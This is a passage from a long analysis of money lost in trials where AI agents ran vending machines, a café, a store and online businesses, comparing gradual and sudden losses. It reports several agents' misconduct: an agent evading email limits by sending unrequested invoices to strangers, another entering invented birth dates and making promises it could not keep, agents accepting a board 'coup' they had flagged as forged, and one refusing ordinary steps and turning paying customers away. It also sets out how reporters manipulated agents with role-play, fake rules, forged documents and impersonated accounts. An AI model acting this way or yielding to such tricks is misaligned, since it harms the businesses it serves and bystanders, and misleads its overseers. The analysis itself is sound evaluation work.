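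But a supervisor who checked the order only against the agent's instructions might have approved it. Forty cubes matched the instructions' limit of ten in the machine and thirty in storage. That limit made sense for snacks but didn't account for price.

The comparison with shop B also has a weakness. Nobody wanted the gadgets at full price, whereas Lewis-Kraus describes the demand for cubes as nearly universal, and Anthropic says that the items the agent sold below cost could have had high margins. If the staff would have paid more than the cubes cost, buying them was a good decision. The agent lost the money afterwards by quoting prices without looking up the cost, and it could have raised the price at any point before the cubes sold out. Lewis-Kraus also mentions price swings, which suggests that the agent set the price several times and could have corrected it each time.

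If each sale counts as a separate decision, the episode is a series of small errors. Spread evenly over 40 cubes, a loss of $150 to $170 is about $4 each, little more than the price of a can of Coke Zero. The ten costliest sales would then make up at most about a fifth of the month's net loss, while the whole episode, counted as one decision, could make up as much as 85%. The actual losses were less even, since the shop gave away at least one cube and lost the full amount it had paid for it.

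The order of events also affects which decisions were mistakes. If the agent had already promised low prices through its pre-order service, the mistakes were in those quotes, because by the time it bought the cubes it could only lose money or break its word. If the purchase came before the sales, as TIME reports, the agent knew, or could have found out, what it had paid before it sold any cubes.

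On balance, the second view fits the evidence better. The demand was real, so the problem was the price rather than the purchase, and the agent seems to have set the price more than once. But the loss still doesn't fully meet the definition of cumulative, because the individual quotes were not plausible. A manager who reviewed any one of those sales and knew the cost would have stopped it. Even when the agent could not see the cost, it could have found it for all 40 cubes with one search or one question to Andon Labs. Counted as a single decision, the loss would also fail the definition because it would be too concentrated.

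### How much of the loss was cumulative

That leaves the slower loss of $1 to $2 a day, plus any losses hidden by the shop's profits. Some of this came from choices a manager might have approved, such as a discount for a customer whose colleague already had one, and some from choices a manager would have refused, such as accepting invented codes. Some may have been labour costs. The losses that meet the definition of cumulative were therefore probably the smaller part of what the shop lost, though they came from the practices the agent resumed after agreeing to stop.

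A 25% discount on a $3 item is worth 75 cents, so the agent would have had to grant 200 such plausible discounts, or nearly six a day for five weeks, to match the $150 the cubes cost it. An office full of people who liked discounts could have claimed that many. But if the item cost the shop $2, most of those sales would still have made a small profit, so the discounts would have slowed the shop's earnings without lowering its net worth.

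Most of the shop's drop from its starting $1,000 came from the tungsten cubes, unless profits on other goods hid large losses elsewhere. But a competent manager would have charged nearly everyone full price and sold the Irn-Bru, and compared with that, the shop may have given up as much through discounts as through the cubes. An owner deciding whether to keep the agent would care about this second comparison, though there is no firm figure for it because nobody ran the same shop with a human in charge.

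## Large, sudden losses and customers who set out to cause them

The tungsten cubes probably cost Anthropic's shop $150 to $170 in a day. By August 2025, an agent at one of Andon Labs' office vending machines had made a customer a promise worth about 300 times as much, after only a few messages. If losses like this are common, owners have reason to worry less about small discounts and more about single decisions.

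### The Happy Hour

The agent, an instance of Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders for things the shop didn't stock. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing he wanted and asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1, though he hadn't asked for a discount.

A second customer, Ben, then asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been an ordinary prepayment. Ben told it to redo the maths, since 1,000 credits of $50 each came to $50,000. The agent agreed and called the deal an incredible investment. Moments later, it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

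The table shows what each version of the deal would do to the shop's net worth, counting credit at face value.

| Deal | Cash the shop receives | Credit it owes | Change in net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer to Mark | $1 | $50 | −$49 |
| Ben's request, as the agent first read it | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Ben's request, as he corrected it | $1,000 | $50,000 | −$49,000 |
| The same deal, paid for with credit | $0 | $49,000 | −$49,000 |

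Letting Ben pay with credit doesn't change the total, because the shop gives up $1,000 of cash but also owes him $1,000 less. It does mean the shop receives no cash. Ben also put $13 of other Happy Hour orders on his account, which left him with $48,987 of credit.

Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000. The true cost would depend on what Ben bought. At ordinary prices, with goods that cost the shop $2 selling for $3, the shop would have spent about $32,700 to supply him. At Happy Hour prices, he could have bought nearly 49,000 items of any kind, and the items for sale included a Tesla Cybertruck.

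A customer called Adam had asked for the truck. The agent added it for $1 to a bill that already included three tungsten cubes for $3 and a $10 bundle. After somebody asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for advice. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. That cost was about 35 times the total sales of all seven of Andon Labs' machines up to then. In the same message, the agent listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although he had paid in credit. It also reported a balance of about $1,001. If that balance included Ben's $1,000, the shop had only about a dollar.

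At most, a competent manager might have approved the first step. Selling the snacks in the machine for $1 each is a normal way to draw a crowd, and the shop can't lose more than those snacks cost. Extending the $1 price to special orders removes that limit. The credit is even harder to defend, because the loss is visible in the offer itself, where anyone can see that $50 is more than $1. When the agent at Anthropic's shop underpriced metal cubes, it at least lacked a number that it would have had to look up.

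Andon Labs suspects that the agent was pursuing a different goal. A customer had asked it to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and it gave Ben ten out of ten for both. That may explain the decision, but a manager wouldn't approve it for that reason.

### Losses on paper and money lost

The agent eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders, so the $49,000 and the $493,345 were losses on paper, the amounts the shop would have lost by keeping its promises. A realised loss is cash or goods that are actually gone. A shop with $1,000 can promise any amount, but it can't lose much more than its cash and stock unless somebody else pays its bills.

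An approval step prevented another paper loss from becoming real. The agents' Slack software showed them only each user's name, so some people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order. Human reviewers also stopped an email to MIT in which an agent tried to license new algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million.

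The MacBooks are a harder case for the plausibility test than the Cybertruck. Employees sometimes follow odd instructions from the people they work for, and the agent couldn't see that the account was fake. But it could have checked with Andon Labs through another channel. If a laptop costs $1,000, even a 1% chance that the message was fake means an expected loss of about $10 per laptop, far more than checking would cost.

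Cancelling is not always an option. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an agent's promise can bind a business that led a reasonable customer to believe the agent could make it. In a related Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and awarded him damages.

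Hinojosa contrasts this with the case of a small British shop, whose owner described it online in February 2026. A customer had spent an hour talking the shop's chatbot into an 80% discount and then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The checkout rejected the discount code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

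The most absurd promises may be the easiest to escape, because nobody could reasonably believe that $1 buys a Cybertruck. A believable mistake is more dangerous. The chatbot of a BMW dealership in Toronto offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his car, exactly what he still owed on it, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe*. The customer hadn't tried to trick anybody. The chatbot had apparently confused the loan balance with the purchase price, and its offer was about $7,000 too high. An employee noticed and withdrew it. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records that the dealership honoured the offer only after media scrutiny.

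### Three weeks in a newsroom

The Wall Street Journal's vending machine lost real goods. Anthropic chose the newsroom as a hostile setting outside its control, partly because its own staff were getting tired of tricking the agent.

In The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, recounts that only a handful of journalists could write to the agent at first. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and objected to selling cigarettes or underwear. Then the Journal let nearly 70 people write to it. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and sent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. The agent responded by announcing an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything free for two hours the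 next Monday.

The prices might have gone back up afterwards, but Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, told the agent that it was breaking a company rule about revealing people's identities and must stop charging for goods. He had made up the rule. The agent complied and cut every price on the machine to zero.

Around the same time, the agent bought the PlayStation, supposedly for marketing, along with a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000, although Stern's headline puts the loss at "hundreds". The PlayStation may explain the difference, since it sells for around $500 and the Journal returned it.

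This took about a week. The losses began within days of the machine's arrival, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, though nobody has published the exact date. The newsroom shop lost money more than twenty times as fast as Anthropic's first shop, or about ten times as fast if the refund halved the loss.

Most of the loss also came from about five decisions. One was the agent's decision to set the prices to zero. The touch screen then applied those prices to every item automatically, so all the free bags of chips resulted from that one decision. The others were the free-for-all and three strange purchases.

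Stern's approval step did not prevent this. Under the first version's rules, the PlayStation, the fish and the wine all needed her consent, so she presumably gave it. She was there to find out what the agent would do, and a good story was worth more to her than the shop's $1,000. An approval step works only if the approver has a reason to refuse. Stern's also covered only purchases, so the agent could cut prices to zero without asking anyone.

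The second version had a newer model and the chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while the shop agent turned down requests for lower prices. Long came back with a forged document stating that the company existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales.

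The shop agent warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash demanded that a colleague confirm the meeting. Then the two agents talked it over, Cash accepted the coup, and everything was free again. The agents had less excuse than a manager fooled by a good forgery, because they had already identified the fraud. The Journal gives no separate figure for the cost of this second collapse.

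### Slow persuasion

The loss may have had a gradual cause. Over Long's 140 messages, the agent went from refusing almost everything to giving way bit by bit. Most of its replies to her were probably harmless, since playing along with a joke about Moscow costs a shop nothing.

The loss was still sudden. If 139 replies lose nothing and the next one gives away the stock, a single decision accounts for the whole loss. Each turn of Quinn's dial, by contrast, adds a little of the pain. The difference matters to a supervisor, who could have stopped the free-for-all after reading only the announcement but would not have seen a problem from reading one of shop A's $1.50 discounts.

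The British chatbot is closer to Quinn's case, because it kept raising the same discount. Suppose it added ten percentage points at a time on a £1,000 order. Each step would give away another £100, and no step would look much worse than the one before. But the final discount code was for the full 80%, so a single check at the end was enough to catch it, and the checkout system ran that check.

A sudden loss can have a gradual cause, which affects how to prevent it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom agent's context window had filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. If so, the length of the conversation may have contributed as much to the loss as Long's arguments did, and 140 friendly messages about football might also have made the agent easier to manipulate. Nobody seems to have tested this. Barry's trick doesn't settle the question,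 because it came after Long's, when the agent may already have lost track of its instructions. But Ben got his $50,000 of credit with one request and one correction, so a long build-up isn't always necessary.

### Whether these customers count

One objection is that real shops don't have customers like these. The Journal's reporters were trying to make the machine fail, and they lost nothing when a trick didn't work. Logan Graham of Anthropic praised them as the most eloquent "red teamers" (people who attack a system to find its faults) he had ever seen. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Graham also blames the losses at Anthropic's own shop on employees who kept scamming it. Some of them tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

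Some evidence supports the objection. Anthropic found that its agent got much better in the second phase at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but hostile ones could still fool it. A shop with only honest customers would probably avoid most of the sudden losses described here. It would still have the slow losses, and it could still make a mistake like the BMW dealership's.

A shop that is open to the public can't choose its customers, and an AI agent may attract people who want to misuse it. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* describes how Chris White, a software engineer, was looking for a car on a Chevrolet dealership's website when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write some computer code, and it did. His screenshots went viral, and many other people came to see what else they could make it do. Anyone can try this on a chatbot from home, whereas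 few people would walk into a showroom to try it on a salesman.

A few such visitors can wipe out a shop's profits. If the shop earns $1 from each ordinary customer and a successful trick costs it $1,000, one trickster per thousand ordinary customers is enough. If a limit keeps the cost of each trick to $80, the shop breaks even at one per eighty. Nobody has measured how common successful tricksters are outside offices full of testers, so it isn't clear how strict a limit a real shop would need. Honest customers can also add to the losses. Once the newsroom's prices were zero, a journalist who had never tried to trick the agent could take a free snack by following the price on the screen.

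Two databases of AI incidents list the newsroom trial as a failure of the agent, even though customers caused the losses on purpose. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* classifies it as an incident with direct economic harm. The AI Incident Database classifies it as a lack of capability rather than malicious use. These labels deserve little weight, since software produced both and the OECD does not present its entry as an official view. But they fit the owner's situation, because an owner can change the agent and has little control over who writes to it.

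Newer agents may also be harder to fool. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent called Vendo before a conference in June 2026. One of them used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to buy firearms or edible insects. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and then rushed to buy everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. The test was short, and Lichtenberg doesn't mention anyone who persisted for 140 messages.

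## Over-ordering, rent and advertising: a café, a store and online businesses in 2026

Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, lost money without anyone tricking it. It bought too much of some things, forgot to buy others, and ordered food that the kitchen couldn't use. None of the best-known purchases was large. The café therefore comes closer than any other trial to a cumulative loss, although those purchases account for very little of the money lost.

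### The café's first two weeks

About two weeks after opening, the café had sold just over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget. *the barista is human but an ai agent runs this experimental swedish* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, adds that much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs.

Journalists read the early results in opposite ways. PYMNTS titled its article *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), while Futurism blamed needless supplies for the loss of more than three-quarters of the budget. Futurism's explanation is hard to believe given the set-up costs. Mona had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, most of which any manager would have had to do.

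Even the amount the café spent in two weeks is uncertain. It was nearly $22,000 if the takings went into the same account as the budget, or about $16,000 if Andon Labs kept the two separate.

### The Hall of Shame

The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' list, and Futurism adds four first-aid kits. The café's prices are not public, so the costs below are guesses.

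| Purchase | Guessed price | Guessed cost | Might a manager have approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 nitrile gloves | 10 cents each | $300 | Yes |
| 6,000 napkins | 2 cents each | $120 | Yes, at the opening weeks' demand |
| 4 first-aid kits | $25 each | $100 | One or two of them |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes | $3 a kilo | $68 | No |
| 9 litres of coconut milk | $5 a litre | $45 | Perhaps, for drinks |
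| 120 eggs | 30 cents each | $36 | No |

The total is about $670, or roughly 4% of $16,000. Even if the guesses are off by a factor of two, the shelf would account for less than a tenth of the spending.

Some of these orders also look more reasonable when compared with likely use. Two baristas who each change gloves ten times a day use 40 gloves, so 3,000 would last 75 days. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reports 50 to 80 visitors a day early on. If each customer takes two napkins, 6,000 napkins last about six and a half weeks with 65 customers a day, and 300 days with ten. Whether Mona bought too many napkins depends on how many people kept coming, which nobody knew in April.

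The egg order was a different kind of mistake, because Mona could have checked beforehand whether the café had a stove. When the staff pointed out that it didn't, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona ordered canned tomatoes because fresh ones kept spoiling, but they were meant for fresh sandwiches. A supervisor who saw either order would have stopped it.

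### How a forgotten order comes back

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona made many of these purchases after earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. Suppose Mona orders napkins on a Monday. By the time it next checks the supplies, a week of invoices, messages from baristas and its own reasoning has pushed that order out of the window. A café needs napkins, so Mona orders them again.

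Each of these orders is plausible to someone who sees only what is in Mona's context window, but less so given what a quick check would have found. The earlier order was presumably still in Mona's email, and a barista could have looked in the storeroom. It is unclear whether the gloves and napkins came in one order or several. If Mona bought all 3,000 gloves at once, forgetting an earlier order does not explain the purchase.

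Forgetting can lead an agent to buy the same goods twice, but it can also lead it to miss an order and leave the café with too little. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the ordering deadline on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Ordering too little bread can cost a café much more than ordering too much. Suppose a bread roll costs 50 cents and a sandwich earns $4 after ingredients. Twenty surplus rolls would cost the café $10, while being twenty short would cost it $80 in lost sales, which no invoice records. With these numbers, a good manager would order enough rolls to meet demand on about eight days in nine and would throw some away on most days. Some of Mona's surplus bread was therefore not a mistake, and the days without sandwiches may have cost more than the glove order.

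### $15,000 out, $9,000 in

In about two months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café paid its suppliers around $15,000 and took in about $9,000. The difference matches the $6,000 loss that ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports for Gemini's time in charge.

A competent manager who kept food, drink and packaging to a third of sales would have paid suppliers about $3,000. Mona paid $15,000, which is $12,000 more. Over-ordering cost the café at most that difference, because some of the money may have bought equipment and some of the goods were probably still in the storeroom. If over-ordering does account for most of the $12,000, the Hall of Shame was a small part of it. The baristas chose items for that shelf because they were funny, and most of the excess would have been ordinary milk, pastries and bread. That would be a cumulative loss. But if the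 $15,000 included an expensive coffee machine, a single purchase would explain more of the excess. Only the invoices could show which was the case.

The $6,000 doesn't seem to include wages or rent, and even a good manager would probably have struggled to pay them by the end of the two months. The first $5,700 of sales took about two weeks, or about $400 a day. If the two months ran from the opening, the remaining $3,300 took more than six weeks, or roughly $70 a day. If a barista costs $20 an hour including taxes, an eight-hour day costs $160. At $400 a day in sales, the café has about $270 left after ingredients, enough for the barista and something towards the rent. At $70 a day, it has less than $50 left and couldn't pay the barista however carefully the manager ordered.

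The café might never have had its $400 days under a human manager. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), when a reporter asked through a barista in June, Mona said it wanted a warm neighbourhood place where people come for the novelty of a café run largely by an AI. The agent's mistakes were part of the attraction, and the press coverage was free advertising. An ordinary new café on the same street would have wasted less bread, but it would probably have sold fewer sandwiches in April.

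### A new model and a bill for thinking

Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which had the opposite problem and tended to stop reordering. This lowers supplier bills immediately, and the accounts look healthier for a few days because the café is selling stock it has already paid for. Then items run out while the café still has to pay rent and wages, much as at shop C, where one forgotten order emptied the shelves.

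The café's results under Gemini and GPT-5.5 are hard to compare because the café's novelty was wearing off when the model changed, and GPT-5.5 inherited Gemini's stock. An agent that inherits thousands of napkins is right not to buy more. Without stock counts from the day of the switch, it is hard to say how much of the change that followed was due to neglect.

By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti reports that on many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, which left nothing to pay for supplies such as coffee beans. Judging by the early figures, each customer spent between $5 and $8, so ten purchases would bring in at most $80.

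AI companies charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent has to read a lot before each step. The bill depends on how much work the agent does, which may have little to do with how many customers the café has. On a quiet day, the agent still handles supplier emails, staff schedules and questions from baristas.

A manager hired at $20 an hour would have cost $160 for an eight-hour day, quite possibly more than the model did. But the café was too small to pay any manager, and the owner of such a place would normally do the job unpaid. A simpler baseline is a standing weekly order for the same milk, coffee and bread, which a barista adjusts when the fridge looks full. That would cost almost nothing, and with ten customers a day it might well have done better than both models, though nobody has reported trying it.

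### Andon Market

The San Francisco store had far more money than the café, but its losses are harder to trace to particular decisions. *What happens when AI runs a store* (Sources) reported that Luna had spent about $13,000 by around the start of May, within weeks of the store's opening. In August, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the store had made sales but no profit. A month later, a Slashdot headline described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast, but gave no figure for the loss.

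If $13,000 was a month's spending, the $100,000 budget would last less than eight months of a 36-month lease. But new shops spend heavily at the start, so the later months probably cost less.

Luna chose the brand, opening hours, prices and stock, and commissioned a mural. The store sells books, candles, prints, games and its own merchandise. Alex Heath, who writes Sources, thought the store felt like a normal gift shop in some ways but that the selection was off. If people look around and leave without buying, Luna's selection may be one reason.

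Luna didn't choose the lease or the checkout. Andon Labs made customers phone Luna to complete a purchase. The shop has no technical need for this, but Andon Labs wants people to experience an AI checkout. Some customers may enjoy the call, but it may discourage others from buying. An independent manager could have installed an ordinary till.

Luna only partly controls the cost of wages. It sets the opening hours, but Andon Labs guarantees the staff's pay. If Luna closed the store on Tuesdays because nobody shopped then, it might save little.

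Fixed costs can make a store lose money however well it is managed. Suppose rent and wages come to $10,000 a month and the average item sells for $10 more than it cost. The store then has to sell 1,000 items a month, or about 33 a day, to break even. A better manager might pick nicer candles and sell ten a day where Luna sells five, but would still lose about $7,000 a month, against Luna's $8,500. Most of the loss would come from rent and wages, as at shop D, where sound choices still left revenue below costs.

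An employee also told Heath that customers regularly haggle with Luna for discounts. Repeated requests like these led the agent in Anthropic's office to give discounts. It is unknown how often Luna gives in, or by how much.

### Seventeen late shifts

Small decisions did add up in one episode at the store, though the cost was probably low. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

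Almost any manager would forgive one late arrival, and a warning is a sensible response to the third or fourth. By the tenth, the overall pattern matters more than the latest excuse. Luna seems to have judged each case on its own until somebody asked about the whole record. Claudius had likewise rejected its own discounts when an employee asked about the policy as a whole.

If the employee was 15 minutes late each time and earned $20 an hour, the lost time was worth about $85. The store may have lost more if it opened late, but it can't have lost much on a morning when no customers came.

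Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. His remark is one of the few direct comparisons with a human manager in these trials, but it is an opinion about a decision that probably had little effect on the store's finances.

Whether the store's loss counts as a failure depends on what Andon Labs wanted from it. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the company, and admits that his own article helps. A competent manager hired to sell candles would not have attracted that coverage. If the publicity brings in one good contract to test an AI developer's models, a $100,000 shop could be cheap advertising.

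### Fifteen online businesses

In Andon Labs' results for MMM-Bench (Make Me a Million-Bench), all fifteen online businesses lost money, even though they had no lease and no staff to pay. The models also had to come up with the business ideas themselves, so a bad location can't explain the losses.

| Business | Model | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 | $177 |
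| Tacky & Bright | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | $95 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | $104 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2 | $503 |
| Rescheck Desk | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 | $134 |
| Exhibit Volume | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 |
| Shack Atlas | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $30 |
| Jolly Take | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $81 |
| Gathered Portrait | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $254 |
| Nolan Drawing Office | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $64 |
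| Giltpost | Gemini 4 Neon | 0 | $303 |
| Pine & Crew | Gemini 4 Neon | 0 | $130 |
| Hearthwish | Gemini 4 Neon | 0 | $273 |
| DayRun Print | Gemini 4 Neon | 0 | $311 |
| ClearLoad | Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $265 |

The twelve sales brought in $825.91, and the losses came to $2,742. The businesses had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They could not contact strangers to find customers. Faisal reports that every sale came through Google Ads.

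Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow any. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy.

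By that standard, a person who left each $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Doing nothing is a fair baseline because an investor can always choose it, but it is a poor test of a manager. Nearly every new business spends money before it earns any, and 77 hours leaves little time to earn it back.

### What Claude's advertising bought

Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales, worth $697.91, and lost an average of $203 per business. These figures imply that it spent about $1,711 across the five businesses, much of it on advertising. It spent an average of about $155 per sale and took in about $63.

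About 1.7% of clicks on its ads led to a purchase. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks, which at 4% would have produced 26 sales and roughly $1,640 in revenue. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, the five businesses would have lost about $70 between them instead of $1,013.

So more than 90% of Claude's loss might disappear if it converted visitors as well as a typical business does. That typical rate, 4%, is the best human baseline in any of the real-money trials, but it is rough because it presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, while Claude's websites were days old. A person starting from nothing on 30 November might also have converted only 1.7% of visitors.

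The advertising loss was made up of many small ones. If all of Claude's spending went on ads, a click cost about $2.60 and brought in $1.08 on average. Each click therefore lost about $1.50, the size of shop A's discounts, and no single click looks like a mistake. However, advertisers usually set a daily budget and let the software buy the clicks. The total loss doesn't show whether Claude set each budget once, which would be perhaps five decisions with running costs, or looked at the results every few hours and chose to continue, which would be many more.

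Nearly half of Claude's loss came from the funeral programmes. They earned $338 from two sales, more than any other business, but Claude spent about $841 on them. Rescheck Desk, which sells energy-code reports to builders, did better, earning $316 from four sales after spending about $450. Some of that spending was probably on one-time purchases, such as a web address. A sensible owner might drop the funeral programmes and give Rescheck Desk another month. The ranking at 77 hours counts the money Claude lost but not whatever it learned about its customers. Astra ended with more cash but very little idea of what would sell.

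Neon lost the most, an average of $256, and made one sale for $128. It was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. It also entered invented birth dates on two sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Those promises could have become expensive if more customers had come.

### Seven agents who mostly slept

The MMM-Bench losses leave out the cost of running the models. An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), suggests how much that cost can matter. It gave each of seven agents $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, with instructions to make as much money as possible, starting immediately.

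None of the agents had a paying customer, and the only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 on real purchases and about $2,800 on model usage, which was nearly nine-tenths of the total cost. Model usage averaged $400 per agent, more than the $300 each agent managed.

The agents made 27,053 tool calls at about 10 cents each. For each call, the models read around 10,000 tokens and wrote fewer than 300, so most of the text they processed was old material that they had to reread before acting. Ten cents is a reasonable price for looking up a supplier or checking an inbox, but together the calls cost nearly eight times as much as everything the agents bought. This expense fits the definition of a cumulative loss better than most of the shops' mistakes do, and it doesn't appear in the agents' bank balances.

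If the fifteen MMM-Bench businesses used as much computing as these agents did, running their models cost about $6,000, more than twice the published loss. The real figure may be quite different because the models and software differed. But Astra beat Claude by only $113 per business, so a modest difference in computing costs could reverse that order.

Nearly all of Bottleneck Labs' agents spent most of their time paused, having told the software to wake them later. One, running on the model Muse, stayed paused for more than 40 hours without a break. Pausing makes sense for an agent that is waiting for a reply, since it saves 10 cents a step, but it doesn't help a business that nobody has heard of. The seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors between them, and their paid advertisements appeared 76 times.

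A person who did nothing would have kept the $300 and spent nothing on computing. A person who did odd jobs for three days would probably have earned something, but a fair comparison would have to count the cost of their labour. The $400 of model usage comes to about $5.60 for each of the 72 hours. Few people would work for that rate, but the agent was idle for most of that time, and few people would expect to be paid for idle hours.

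### Invoices to strangers

The agents sent 2,797 emails, many of them unsolicited. An agent running on Grok 4.5 took 373 addresses from a public thread where programmers look for work and offered to rewrite the programmers' résumés. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day.

The agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of people's software. When email services limited its messages, it found that the payment company Stripe emails customers when they are invoiced, so it sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who hadn't ordered anything. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive, but concluded that it was a legitimate sales action because the recipients had already received a free check. The Grok agent did the same for another $81, bringing the total invoiced to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

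The agent reasoned in small steps. Free samples and follow-up emails are ordinary marketing. Switching to another email service after reaching a limit is already doubtful. No competent manager would approve billing someone for work they never ordered, however gradually the agent got there.

None of this appears as a loss. A careless bookkeeper might have recorded the invoices as money due to the business, making it look $12,000 richer although it had no customers. The burden fell on the strangers who had to work out whether they owed anything. Willison has a similar objection to the café. He thinks a person should approve any action that affects people outside the experiment. Mona gave the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a mistaken order. When a cancellation succeeded, it reduced the café's loss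 but took up the supplier's time.

### Nobody ran the same business

No account of these trials describes a person running the same business on the same budget for comparison. For Andon Market, this comparison would require a second lease and another $100,000, and Andon Labs would learn more about gift shops than about AI. A comparison for the online trials would be much cheaper. Giving fifteen people $1,000 and 77 hours each would cost a few thousand dollars in losses plus their pay, and would show whether the loss of $203 per business under Claude was bad, normal or quite good.

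The comparison is harder to arrange for a café because the same April can't be repeated with a different system placing the orders. ZenML describes Andon Labs' partial solution, which is to test agents in a simulated copy of a real business, or "digital clone". In principle, one could copy the café on the day of the switch and start Gemini, GPT-5.5 and a standing order for bread with the same stock. The clone would still need simulated customers, and someone would have to decide how many of them came only to see the AI.

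## What repeated simulations show about gradual decline and sudden breakdown

A simulated shop, unlike the café, can repeat the same year any number of times. The software records every order, price and sale, and a person or a simple rule can run the same business for comparison.

Repeating a simulation also helps to tell small errors from large ones. Suppose 400 customers a month ask shop A's agent for a $1.50 discount, and it agrees about half the time. The monthly loss averages $300 and usually falls between $270 and $330, because generous days and strict days mostly cancel out. If another agent has a one-in-five chance each month of a blunder that costs $1,500, its average loss is also $300, but it loses nothing in most months and $1,500 in the rest. Results that cluster below the baseline therefore point to many small errors, or to one error that the agent repeats every time, while widely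 scattered results point to breakdowns.

### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes Andon Labs' first simulated vending machine. As in Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and another language model writes their replies. A sub-agent, which stands in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

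For each product, a language model picks a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to the price. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1, has a reference price of $2 and normally sells ten a day, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1.5%. At $2, the shop earns $10 a day on it. At $1.80, it sells 11.5 a day but earns only $9.20. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather, reduces them if the machine holds too many different products, adds some random variation, and limits sales to the stock available.

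Pricing this drink 20 cents too low costs the shop 80 cents a day, or nearly $300 a year. Small errors can therefore easily add up in the simulation.

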